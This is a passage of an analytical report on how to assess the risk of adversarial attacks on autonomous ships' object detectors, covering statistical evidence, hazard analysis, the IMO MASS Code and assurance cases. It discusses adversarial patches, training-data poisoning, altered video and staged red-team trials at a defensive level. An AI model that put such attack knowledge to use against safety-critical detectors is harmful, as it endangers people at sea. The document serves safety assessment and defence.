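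At about the same time, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a test would have to run for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for a single failure is more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They assumed a constant chance of failure per input, and noted that even more testing would be needed if that chance changed over time.

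Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Suppose ships were allowed at most one fatal collision in 10,000 vessel-years. By the rule of three, showing this with the same confidence would take 30,000 vessel-years without a fatal collision, or a thousand ships operating for 30 years.

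### In defense of operating experience

Other researchers think these results have made people too pessimistic. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, used crash data from several countries and found that autonomous cars would typically need only millions of miles to demonstrate their safety with 95% confidence. The exception was Sweden, where they would need 1.9 billion miles because human drivers there have so few fatal crashes. The amount of experience needed therefore depends heavily on the human safety record used for comparison.

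Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, engineers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini write that their original paper never set a fixed limit on what testing can show, though it is commonly read that way. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests possible, so much of the doubt is now about whether the simulation is realistic. They still consider their basic message valid, but would put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claim.

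Operating experience is most useful for checking modest claims. A small USV that surveys a closed area may need to meet a much less demanding standard than a container ship in a busy strait. A few hundred vessel-years could then be enough to check its rate of accidental collisions, if they are reliably recorded. Collisions are much easier to record reliably than attacks because they leave damage.

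### Adding other evidence to a clean record

Conservative Bayesian inference combines operating experience with other evidence. Assessors rarely have grounds for assigning a prior probability to every possible failure rate, so the method requires only a partial prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its design goal. The assessor then calculates the least favorable result that any complete prior consistent with that belief could give.

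Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to the problem that Kalra and Paddock had studied. They assumed that the design goal was a car 100 times safer than a human driver. To claim with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that they meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death, and one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

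When there have been no failures, the calculation is short enough to apply to attacks. Let $p$ be the rate the assessor wants to rule out, $\epsilon$ a much lower rate that attacks may already be below, and $\theta$ the starting confidence that they are. The exposure needed for 95% confidence is

$$T = \frac{\ln\left(19\,\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)}{r\,(p - \epsilon)}$$

The 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.0003 and the assessor wants to show that there are fewer than 0.03 attacks per vessel-year.

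| Starting confidence $\theta$ | Vessel-years needed if every attack becomes public | Vessel-years needed if one in twenty does |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25 | 500 |
| 50% | 99 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 173 | 3,500 |

With even starting odds, the requirement is almost the same as the rule of three's 100 vessel-years. A starting confidence of 90% cuts it to a quarter, but it's unclear what could justify such confidence about attacks. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest evidence such as simulations and the verification of simple backup systems that can bring the car to a safe stop. That evidence is about the car itself, but the rate of attempted attacks depends on what potential attackers want and know, which inspecting a ship can't reveal. Engineering evidence is more useful for estimating the chance that an attempt succeeds.

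Under this method, the assessor also can't claim that the cars are safer than the design goal, however long they drive without a death, because the starting belief doesn't support any stronger claim.

### Software updates and coarse logs

Experience with one version of a program is weaker evidence about the next. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They suggest that the only way to be confident in a fix is to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure that the fix caused.

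Zhao and colleagues calculated how many further miles an update would require for an assessor who began with 90% confidence in the design goal and had seen the old version drive 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the update requires no further miles. It requires 19 million if the assessor is 99% confident and 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident, far more than the old version's 69 million. The number is so high because the assessor had strong evidence about the old version's design but has only a comparison for the new one. The same figures apply to moving an unchanged car to a new city, so they are also relevant to a ship that changes its route.

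Updates matter even more for attacks, because many evasion attacks depend on the details of a model. Retraining a detector may make an old adversarial patch useless or introduce a backdoor from a newly downloaded dataset. Suppose a fleet has sailed 100 vessel-years, but only the last five vessel-years with its current detector. With perfect recording, the upper limit on attacks that exploit this detector is 0.6 per vessel-year, not the 0.03 calculated from all 100.

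What can be inferred from a fleet's records also depends on how detailed they are. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. Some logs record that the monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Salako and Muhammad found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims about safety, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

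It can also be hard to judge whether each decision was correct. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the outcome doesn't show whether it needed to brake, so an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. The same problem arises when a ship turns to avoid an object that isn't there. A fleet that logs only collisions would have no record of an attack that caused a needless turn, so its lack of recorded attacks would not be evidence against attacks of that kind.

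### Why attackers differ from wear and weather

A constant rate is a reasonable approximation for many natural causes of failure. Fog, for example, is about as common from year to year, whether or not ships have cameras. Attackers, however, can wait, learn and change their targets. Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil industry has new risk factor* argues that probabilities based on past events are of limited use for terrorism because adversaries adapt and invent new methods.

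The vessel incidents in MCAD show how badly a constant rate can predict. Projecting the 2001–2015 rate forward would have given about 5 incidents over the next ten years, but MCAD recorded 60. If closer attention explains part of the increase, then $r$ was changing, which causes the same error.

Attackers also copy each other. A published pattern that defeats a popular detector could be used against every ship that uses that detector, whereas a failed bearing on one ship doesn't make bearings fail on others. Attacks would then come in bursts, and the quiet periods between them would be poor evidence about the future. Suppose new groups start attacking detectors at a constant rate per calendar year, however many ships are at sea. Even with perfect recording, ten years without an attack would only put this rate below 0.3 a year. That limit would be the same whether the fleet had sailed 89 vessel-years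 or 8,900 in that time, although a larger fleet would give attackers more ships to target.

A larger fleet can also attract more attackers. Few people have a reason to study a detector that runs on three ships, but if it ran on 3,000, a working attack would be much more useful to criminals or a hostile state. Most of the period without recorded attacks comes from years when attackers had the least to gain, so a low past rate may be a poor guide to the risk for a large fleet. Publishing a risk estimate can also affect the risk, because an operator who cites the lack of recorded attacks to justify weaker defenses becomes a better target.

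*A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* describes a proposal to model break-ins by the attacker's effort rather than by time alone. Effort would include education, skill and experience. If a red team spent 300 skilled hours attacking a detector without success, that would put the success rate below about 0.01 per hour. This figure applies only to attackers with similar skills and access, and it assumes that the team's progress doesn't accumulate, though it usually does. Even so, the test provides evidence about an attack's chance of success, which an operating record with no attacks can't provide.

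### When a clean record would be informative

A record of zero attacks becomes strong evidence when the expected number of recorded attacks, $r\lambda T$, is well above three. This requires a lot of sailing, good logs that people review, and attackers with a strong motive.

Suppose 200 autonomous vessels work for five years in waters where an armed group already attacks shipping. They save raw images whenever radar and camera disagree, and outside analysts review the images and publish their findings, so that 30% of attacks become public. If the group deceived each vessel's detector once every ten years on average, about 30 attacks would be on record. Finding none would practically exclude that rate. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.01 attacks per vessel-year for waters where a group had a reason to attack.

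Interference with satellite navigation in the Baltic comes close to meeting these conditions, because it affects many ships and crews can easily notice it. If reports of false positions stopped for a year, it would be reasonable to conclude that the interference had largely stopped. Nobody could draw that conclusion about adversarial patches, because there were no reports to begin with and few vessels keep the images that would reveal a patch.

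For attackers who want publicity, $r$ is close to 1, so the lack of any known claim of responsibility is stronger evidence that they have not attacked. However, they may have had few autonomous ships to target.

Operators could also measure part of $r$. In safe conditions, and with a person ready to take control of the vessel, they could send a boat past it carrying a pattern known to defeat its detector, without warning the people who review the vessel's logs. If the reviewers recognized 12 of 40 such passes as suspicious, the chance of noticing and recognizing an attack of this kind would be about 30%. If operators then published half of the cases they recognized, $r$ would be 0.15. A hundred vessel-years with no recorded attacks would then put the rate of such attacks below 0.2 per vessel-year. Without a measurement, the limit could be 0.03 or 3, depending on the value assumed for $r$.

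## Hazard analysis, safety rules and the case for approval

A government that has to approve an autonomous ship must decide whether attacks matter before any have been recorded. Engineers have the same problem with accidents that have never happened, and they use hazard analysis to identify them in advance. The new international rules for autonomous ships rely heavily on these methods.

### Tracing a missed kayak to its causes

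Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangerous behavior that can occur even when every part of a system works as designed. Analysts start with the loss they want to prevent, such as the death of a kayaker, and the hazard that can lead to it, such as a ship passing too close to a small craft. They then draw the ship as a set of control loops in which navigation software controls the rudder and engine, sensors supply data about the ship's surroundings, and a remote operator supervises.

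For each command, the analysts consider four ways it could be dangerous. The table lists these for the command to turn away from the kayak.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't give it | The ship holds its course and hits the kayak |
| The software gives it when it shouldn't | The ship turns for a wave crest, into the path of a ferry |
| The command comes too early or too late | The ship starts to turn with 20 seconds left |
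| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The ship returns to its course before it is clear of the kayak |

Finally, the analysts look for causes. The software might fail to turn the ship because glare lowered the detector's score, or because the fusion software dropped a box with no radar match. Someone might have switched off collision avoidance for a test, as happened in Baltimore. The operator might have seen the kayak on the video and assumed that the software had detected it. If the small craft is an attacker's boat, a pattern on its hull might have hidden it from the detector.

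Each cause suggests a design rule. For example, if only the camera has detected a contact within 500 meters, the software should keep that contact until an operator dismisses it.

STPA requires only a plausible path from a cause to a collision, and the Plymouth trial showed that a printed pattern can cause one. Analysts can therefore list an adversarial patch alongside glare, although nobody has recorded one being used against a working ship. But STPA doesn't show how likely any path is. It also covers only the causes that analysts can imagine, and few would have thought of a printed patch in 2010.

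### Failures that nobody has listed

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with this limit more directly. It covers danger that arises without a fault, as when a camera works as designed but can't make out an object against a low sun. Developers classify scenarios as safe or unsafe, and as known or unknown. They redesign the system or restrict its use to handle known unsafe scenarios, such as a kayak against a low sun. They search for unknown ones through testing, which might reveal a problem with detecting a kayak through a window that also reflects the ship's own lights.

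Developers can estimate how much they have yet to discover with a formula that the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised for a different purpose:

$$P_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of trial approaches and $n_1$ is the number of kinds of failure that have occurred exactly once. Suppose a ship makes 400 approaches to small craft and 12 kinds of failure each occur exactly once. The chance that the next approach will reveal a new kind is about 3%. If 8 kinds have occurred exactly once after 4,000 approaches, the chance is about 0.2%.

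The estimate assumes that future approaches will resemble the trials. That is reasonable for weather and ordinary traffic, but an attacker who finds a rare weakness can exploit it every time. ISO 21448 does not cover cybersecurity threats, so developers who follow it still need a separate security analysis.

### Experts' rankings of risk

When data are scarce, risk assessors often ask experts to rate hazards. Chang, Kontovas and colleagues (2021) did this for autonomous ships in *Risk assessment of the operations of maritime autonomous surface ships*. They rated the hazards using failure modes and effects analysis, a standard method for this, and combined the ratings with a Bayesian network. The hazard group "interaction with manned vessels and detection of objects" contributed most to the overall risk, followed by cyberattacks, human error and equipment failure.

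This ranking supports the view that detection deserves close attention. It is less helpful for assessing attacks on detectors. A patch that hides a boat belongs to both of the top two groups, so the ranking doesn't separate the risk of deliberate deception from the risk of fog or a hacked engine control.

Hazard rankings can depend heavily on guesswork. In a simple version of the method, experts score each hazard from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. Suppose they give "glare hides a boat" 9, 6 and 5, for a total of 270, and "a patch hides a boat" 9, 2 and 9, for a total of 162. Glare ranks higher, but raising the patch's frequency score from 2 to 4 increases its total to 324 and reverses the order. With no recorded attacks, the experts have very little basis for choosing between 2 and 4. Chang and colleagues combined their ratings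 in a more sophisticated way, but no way of combining ratings can make up for the lack of data on attacks.

Rankings are most useful early in a project, when they can reveal a hazard that the designers overlooked. Agreement among the experts is weaker evidence if they have all read the same laboratory studies. The results also depend on which hazards are assessed. For example, an attack on a camera's detector could not appear in Haatainen's results because that assessment left out cameras.

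### Which ships the MASS Code covers

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* makes a risk assessment part of a ship's approval. The Code is voluntary, but IMO plans to develop a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by July 1, 2030, and bring it into force on January 1, 2032. According to the committee's report, several delegations considered this schedule unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. IMO accepts that it may have to revisit the 2030 target.

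The Code applies to cargo ships covered by the first chapter of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. These are mostly ships on international voyages. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives a minimum size of 500 gross tonnage. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as is feasible. The Code excludes warships and government ships on noncommercial service.

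Most of the vessels that have provided evidence so far therefore fall outside the Code's normal scope. X18, the survey vessel that sank at Greater Gabbard, was far too small. The US Navy's drone boats are excluded, and so is the Japanese ferry Olympia Dream Seto, because it carries passengers. The container ship Genbu sails between Japanese ports, so Japan would have to choose to apply the Code to it.

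For the ships it covers, the Code sets the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship" as the standard, but it doesn't define that level with an accident rate or detection rate. It mostly describes goals, and the owner and flag state (the country where the ship is registered) must agree on how to meet them. This avoids tying the rules to today's technology, but two flag states could accept very different evidence for the same detector.

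### Lookout and risk assessment

The Code incorporates the COLREGs, which require a proper lookout by sight and hearing as well as by all other available means. The Code itself does not use the word "lookout", but it states that a navigation system should continuously monitor the information needed for safe navigation, analyze the situation and predict how it will develop.

It doesn't specify how far away the system should detect a kayak, how often it may miss one, or which objects the tests should include. A detector that rarely finds kayaks might therefore be approved if neither the owner nor the flag state tests it on them. Most autonomous navigation systems also can't yet evaluate sound signals, so a ship that relies on one seems unable to meet the duty to listen unless a person listens through microphones.

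The risk assessment should cover cyber incidents and software failures as well as familiar hazards such as fire. A footnote lists suitable methods, including STPA and RBAT, a tool developed for the European Maritime Safety Agency. Designers should consider both single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, such as a storm that obscures the camera's view and fills the radar with sea clutter. The protections should be largely independent of each other and more numerous where the risk is higher.

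The chapter's opening paragraph lists the risks to address as those to people on board, the environment and the ship itself, which leaves out people outside the ship, such as a kayaker. A careful assessor would include the kayaker anyway, because other chapters refer to human life and other ships. But the gap is unfortunate, because when a ship has no crew, the people most at risk are all on other vessels or in the water.

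### Operating limits and fallback

Under the Code, a ship should have an "Operational Envelope", a description of the conditions in which it can operate safely. The suggested limits include wind, waves, visibility, time of day and the number of ships nearby. Each autonomous system also has its own limits, called its "Operational Design Domain", and should be able to detect whether it is within them.

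Suppose a flag state approves a camera system for use in visibility of at least 1,000 meters, and fog reduces visibility to 300 meters. If the radar and other systems can keep the ship within its overall operating envelope, the ship is in a "degraded state" and may continue. Otherwise, it should enter a "fallback state" planned in advance, such as slowing down or stopping. The fallback should avoid harm to people and other ships, and the crew or remote operators should receive an alert.

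Continuing in a degraded state may be too dangerous for a kayak that the radar can't detect. The ship covers 300 meters in 49 seconds at 12 knots and in 146 seconds at 4 knots. The assessor should therefore ask which objects each remaining sensor can find, as well as how many still work.

These limits help much less against an adversarial patch. A visibility sensor can measure fog, but a patch can work in clear air even when the camera has no fault. The detector's output doesn't show that it has missed a boat, so the ship appears to be within its limits. The Code allows designers to make the ship slow down when radar and camera disagree without explanation, but doesn't require it.

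Human supervision has a similar weakness. Crew or remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to take control, yet an autonomous function is defined as one that needs no human intervention. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which is based on a late draft of the code, Friedman (2026) sees a tension between the two and questions whether a function could be completely autonomous in practice.

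The software raises no alert for an object it misses, so an operator who waits for one may learn of a kayak only after the ship has hit it. Supervision offers independent protection only if someone is watching the video itself. If one person is responsible for several ships, the assessor should test how often that person notices a kayak that the software has missed.

### Software rules and deliberate deception

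The Code does not mention artificial intelligence, machine learning, adversarial attacks or poisoned training data. Several of its general provisions could still apply to an attack on a detector.

| Attack | Closest provision | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on a passing boat | Test plans should consider incorrect and unexpected inputs | Whether those inputs include patches |
| Poisoned training data | Software should have auditable data sources | Whether anyone checks the images for tampering |
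| Altered video | Ships should have means to detect cyber intrusion or interference | Whether the ship keeps the camera's original images |
| False AIS or satellite signals | Data systems should ensure accuracy and integrity | How to check signals that come from outside the ship |

Under these provisions, a flag state could ask for thorough evidence about attacks, but it could also approve the ship after ordinary cybersecurity checks, without anyone having tried to deceive the detector.

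In IMO's *Proposed amendments to chapter 22 (Special measures to enhance maritime security)* (2025), five countries and IACS, the association of classification societies, warned that other chapters of the Code might not have adequately considered "incidents brought about by malign actors". They argued that autonomous ships would need stronger cybersecurity than traditional ships to be equally safe, because fewer people would be on board and more of the equipment would be networked. They also suggested reviewing all the cybersecurity provisions once the Code was complete.

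The adopted Code contains much of what they proposed. For example, if an attacker compromises a remote operations center, the ship should be able to cut the connection and either enter a fallback state or pass control to a secure location. But the proposal covered intruders and physical attacks, not attempts to deceive a camera from outside the ship.

IMO is also planning a separate, voluntary Maritime Cyber Code, according to *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the Norwegian classification society DNV. A working group will meet in 2027 and could add rules for detectors, but only if its members treat printed patterns that fool detectors as a cyber risk. Compilers of incident databases must also decide whether to classify such patterns this way.

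Under the Code, simulations can supplement full-scale tests but should not replace them. A ship still being tested can sail with a provisional certificate, limited to a set period and area. Major modifications, which may include software updates that could affect security or stability, require an additional survey. Retraining a detector could affect both, so it would be reasonable to treat it as such an update.

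The rule about simulation matters because many simulated tests of collision avoidance leave out detection. If the simulator gives the navigation software the exact position of every vessel, the test shows whether the software chooses a safe maneuver, but not whether the detector would have found those vessels. A ship could pass dozens of these tests and still fail to detect a kayak. Feeding simulated camera images to the detector would test more of the system, though simulated weather is not always realistic. An assessor should therefore ask what input the software received in each test.

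### Class rules and the EU AI Act

Two IACS requirements, E26 and E27, apply to most large ships contracted for construction since July 1, 2024. E26 covers the whole ship. Builders have to list its computer systems, separate its networks into zones, and plan how the crew will detect an attack and recover from it. E27 covers individual systems and requires features such as user authentication, logging and malware protection. The MASS Code mentions both only in a footnote about connectivity.

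These requirements should make it harder to alter a ship's video or replace its detector. They don't protect against an adversarial patch on another boat, because the patch sends nothing over the ship's network, or against a detector that was poisoned before its supplier delivered it.

The EU AI Act requires appropriate measures to protect high-risk AI systems against data poisoning and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause errors. But most of the Act does not apply directly to marine equipment, which the EU regulates under an older directive. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it sets technical standards under that directive.

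The supplier of a ship's detector may therefore have no direct duty to resist adversarial examples until the Commission writes one into those standards. Even then, a detector used under a voluntary code may fall outside the directive, which covers equipment that needs flag state approval under international conventions. The EU has the clearest wording on attacks, but it may not affect a ship's lookout for years.

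### What operators will have to record and report

The MASS Code extends the requirement for a voyage data recorder to every ship it covers, including cargo ships below the usual threshold of 3,000 gross tonnage. Data should be available for at least 30 days and detailed enough to restore "a complete record" of operations, including automated decisions where applicable.

A flag state could reasonably interpret this to include camera images, detector scores and the model version. But the Code doesn't list them, and an owner might argue that a log showing "no contact, course held" fully records the decision. The flag state can settle this by specifying the contents of the log before it approves the ship.

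IMO has also agreed to an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies will report how the voluntary Code works in practice. At the May 2026 session, the working group ran out of time to discuss what the reports should cover. The next opportunity is in mid-December, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026). As of early December, there was therefore no agreed system for reporting missed detections or suspected attacks.

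Delegations disagree about how much information to ask for. According to IMO's report of the May session, Japan proposed a standard feedback form, and the association One Sea proposed standardized data collection with strict deadlines. Others wanted to avoid an excessive burden and take account of developing countries' limited resources. Shipping Australia argues that the phase should be a stress test of the Code rather than a passive reporting exercise. According to DNV, IMO doesn't have to complete the phase before it adopts the mandatory Code, so binding rules could come before much of the evidence.

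A reporting form that covers only accidents would do little to raise the probability that an attack is recorded. A better form would also include how many hours the ship sailed under automatic control, how many vessels it passed closely, how often radar and camera disagreed, and how many of those disagreements someone reviewed. Even a report of no suspicious cases would then be useful, because it would show readers how thoroughly the operator had looked.

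Ordinary accident reports need suitable categories too. In IMO's *Proposal for a new output to revise MSC-MEPC.3/Circ.4/Rev.1* (2026), the Bahamas describes reviewing and reclassifying 7,602 reportable occurrences from 12 years under IMO's existing categories. The proposal is to revise the rules for such reports, and a revision could separate sensor failures from cases in which software missed a clearly visible object. Making this distinction now would take much less work than rereading thousands of reports later.

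### An assurance case for a detector

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The MASS Code doesn't use the term, but for final approval the owner submits something similar: a summary of how the ship meets the agreed requirements, supported by test reports.

AMLAS is a University of York method for building a safety argument for a trained model. Developers start from a hazard to the whole system, derive requirements for the model, and then justify the training data, the training process, the tests and the installation on board.

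Suppose a ship at 12 knots needs 15 seconds to confirm a contact and choose a maneuver, and another 45 seconds to turn clear. It travels 370 meters in that minute. The requirement might be that the detector confirms a kayak at least 370 meters away, in daylight, with waves up to one meter and visibility of at least 1,000 meters. The training data should include kayaks of many colors at that distance and in those conditions. The developers should test the detector on images and approaches they did not use in training. About 300 independent approaches without a late detection would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

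ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, classifies AI by how much it affects safety and by how well existing safety standards fit the technology. A detector that can steer the ship needs stronger evidence than one that only advises an officer. Conventional software standards don't fit large neural networks well, because engineers can't check a network's millions of learned numbers against a specification as they could check ordinary code. Designers can add a simpler safeguard, such as a rule that slows the ship for any strong radar contact on a collision course, whatever the camera shows, though this would not protect a kayak that the radar can't see.

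The table sketches the main claims for a ship that steers itself.

| Claim | Main evidence | How far tests can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The ship recognizes when it leaves its approved conditions | Sensor checks and fallback trials | Well, for conditions it can measure |
| It confirms kayaks at 370 meters or more | Repeated approaches at sea | Well, for similar kayaks and waters |
| Nobody has tampered with the training data | Records of image sources; searches for poisoned images | Partly, since a search can miss some |
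| Patches do not hide a boat long enough to cause a collision | Red-team trials at sea | Partly, since a better patch may exist |
| Intruders cannot alter the video | Penetration tests and network design | Partly, for the methods tried |
| The ship avoids a collision after a missed detection | Trials with the camera's detections suppressed | Well for large steel boats, poorly for kayaks |
| Attacks are rare | Incident records and intelligence about attackers | Not at all |

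The lack of recorded attacks could support only the claim that attacks are rare. That support is weak as long as nobody knows how likely an attack is to be recorded. The record also comes mostly from small vessels with other detectors.

An assessor can test a security argument by removing the claim that no attacks have been recorded and checking whether the remaining evidence still shows that the ship could withstand an attack. The incident record can still help to set priorities, such as funding network security before specialized defenses against adversarial patches.

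The assessor can also turn the problem around and calculate how many attempts the ship could tolerate:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{R}{p_s\,p_c}$$

$R$ is the highest acceptable rate of collisions caused by attacks, $p_s$ is the chance that an attempted attack deceives the detector, and $p_c$ is the chance that the deception leads to a collision. If the flag state accepts one such collision per 10,000 vessel-years, and trials suggest that $p_s$ is at most 20% and $p_c$ at most 5%, the ship could tolerate one attempt per 100 vessel-years. If a radar check and a lower speed reduced $p_c$ to 0.5%, it could tolerate one attempt per 10 vessel-years.

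This calculation does not require knowing the true attack rate. The assessor still has to judge whether one attempt every ten vessel-years is plausible on the planned route, but that is easier than judging whether attacks happen at all. The trials should use the conditions an attacker would choose, such as severe glare and spray, because averages over ordinary weather would make the ship look safer than it is.

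### The case for gradual deployment

Developers and some governments argue that much of the necessary evidence can come only from ships in service. Their argument is strong because simulations leave out much of what happens at sea, and no trial before approval could be long enough to demonstrate extreme reliability. Human lookouts also miss things, as in the collision on Lake Erie. If autonomous systems are better than tired officers at finding other ships, delaying them will also lead to deaths.

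The MASS Code partly reflects this argument. One of its objectives is to avoid unintended regulatory barriers to new technology, and provisional certificates allow limited operation during testing. The Korean plan to leave the ship's bridge unattended in the open ocean follows the same approach.

A ship with an officer on watch can measure its detector's misses without relying on it. Suppose that over several months the officer reports 200 small craft, and the software detects 194 of them. The software also detects 20 real craft that the officer missed. If the two miss craft independently, the number that both missed is about

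$$\frac{6 \times 20}{194} \approx 0.6$$

The software would then have missed about 7 of 221 craft, or 3%, and the officer about 21, or 9%. It is optimistic to assume that their misses are independent, because fog and waves hide a kayak from both. But the comparison would use the ship's own route, camera and traffic, which no public benchmark includes. The Code's standard is a conventional ship, so comparing the software with an officer would also be a better test of whether it meets that standard than comparing it with a perfect lookout.

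Gradual deployment provides much less evidence about attacks, because an attacker has little to gain while an officer on board can correct the software. Several years without an attack while a crew is on watch would therefore be weak evidence about the risk when there is no crew.

Operators can fill part of this gap by staging attacks on the detector before each step, such as the first voyage with an empty bridge. The flag state could make the next step depend on the results and require a repeat after every major change to the detector. This would take some time at sea, but far less than waiting for a long enough operating record.
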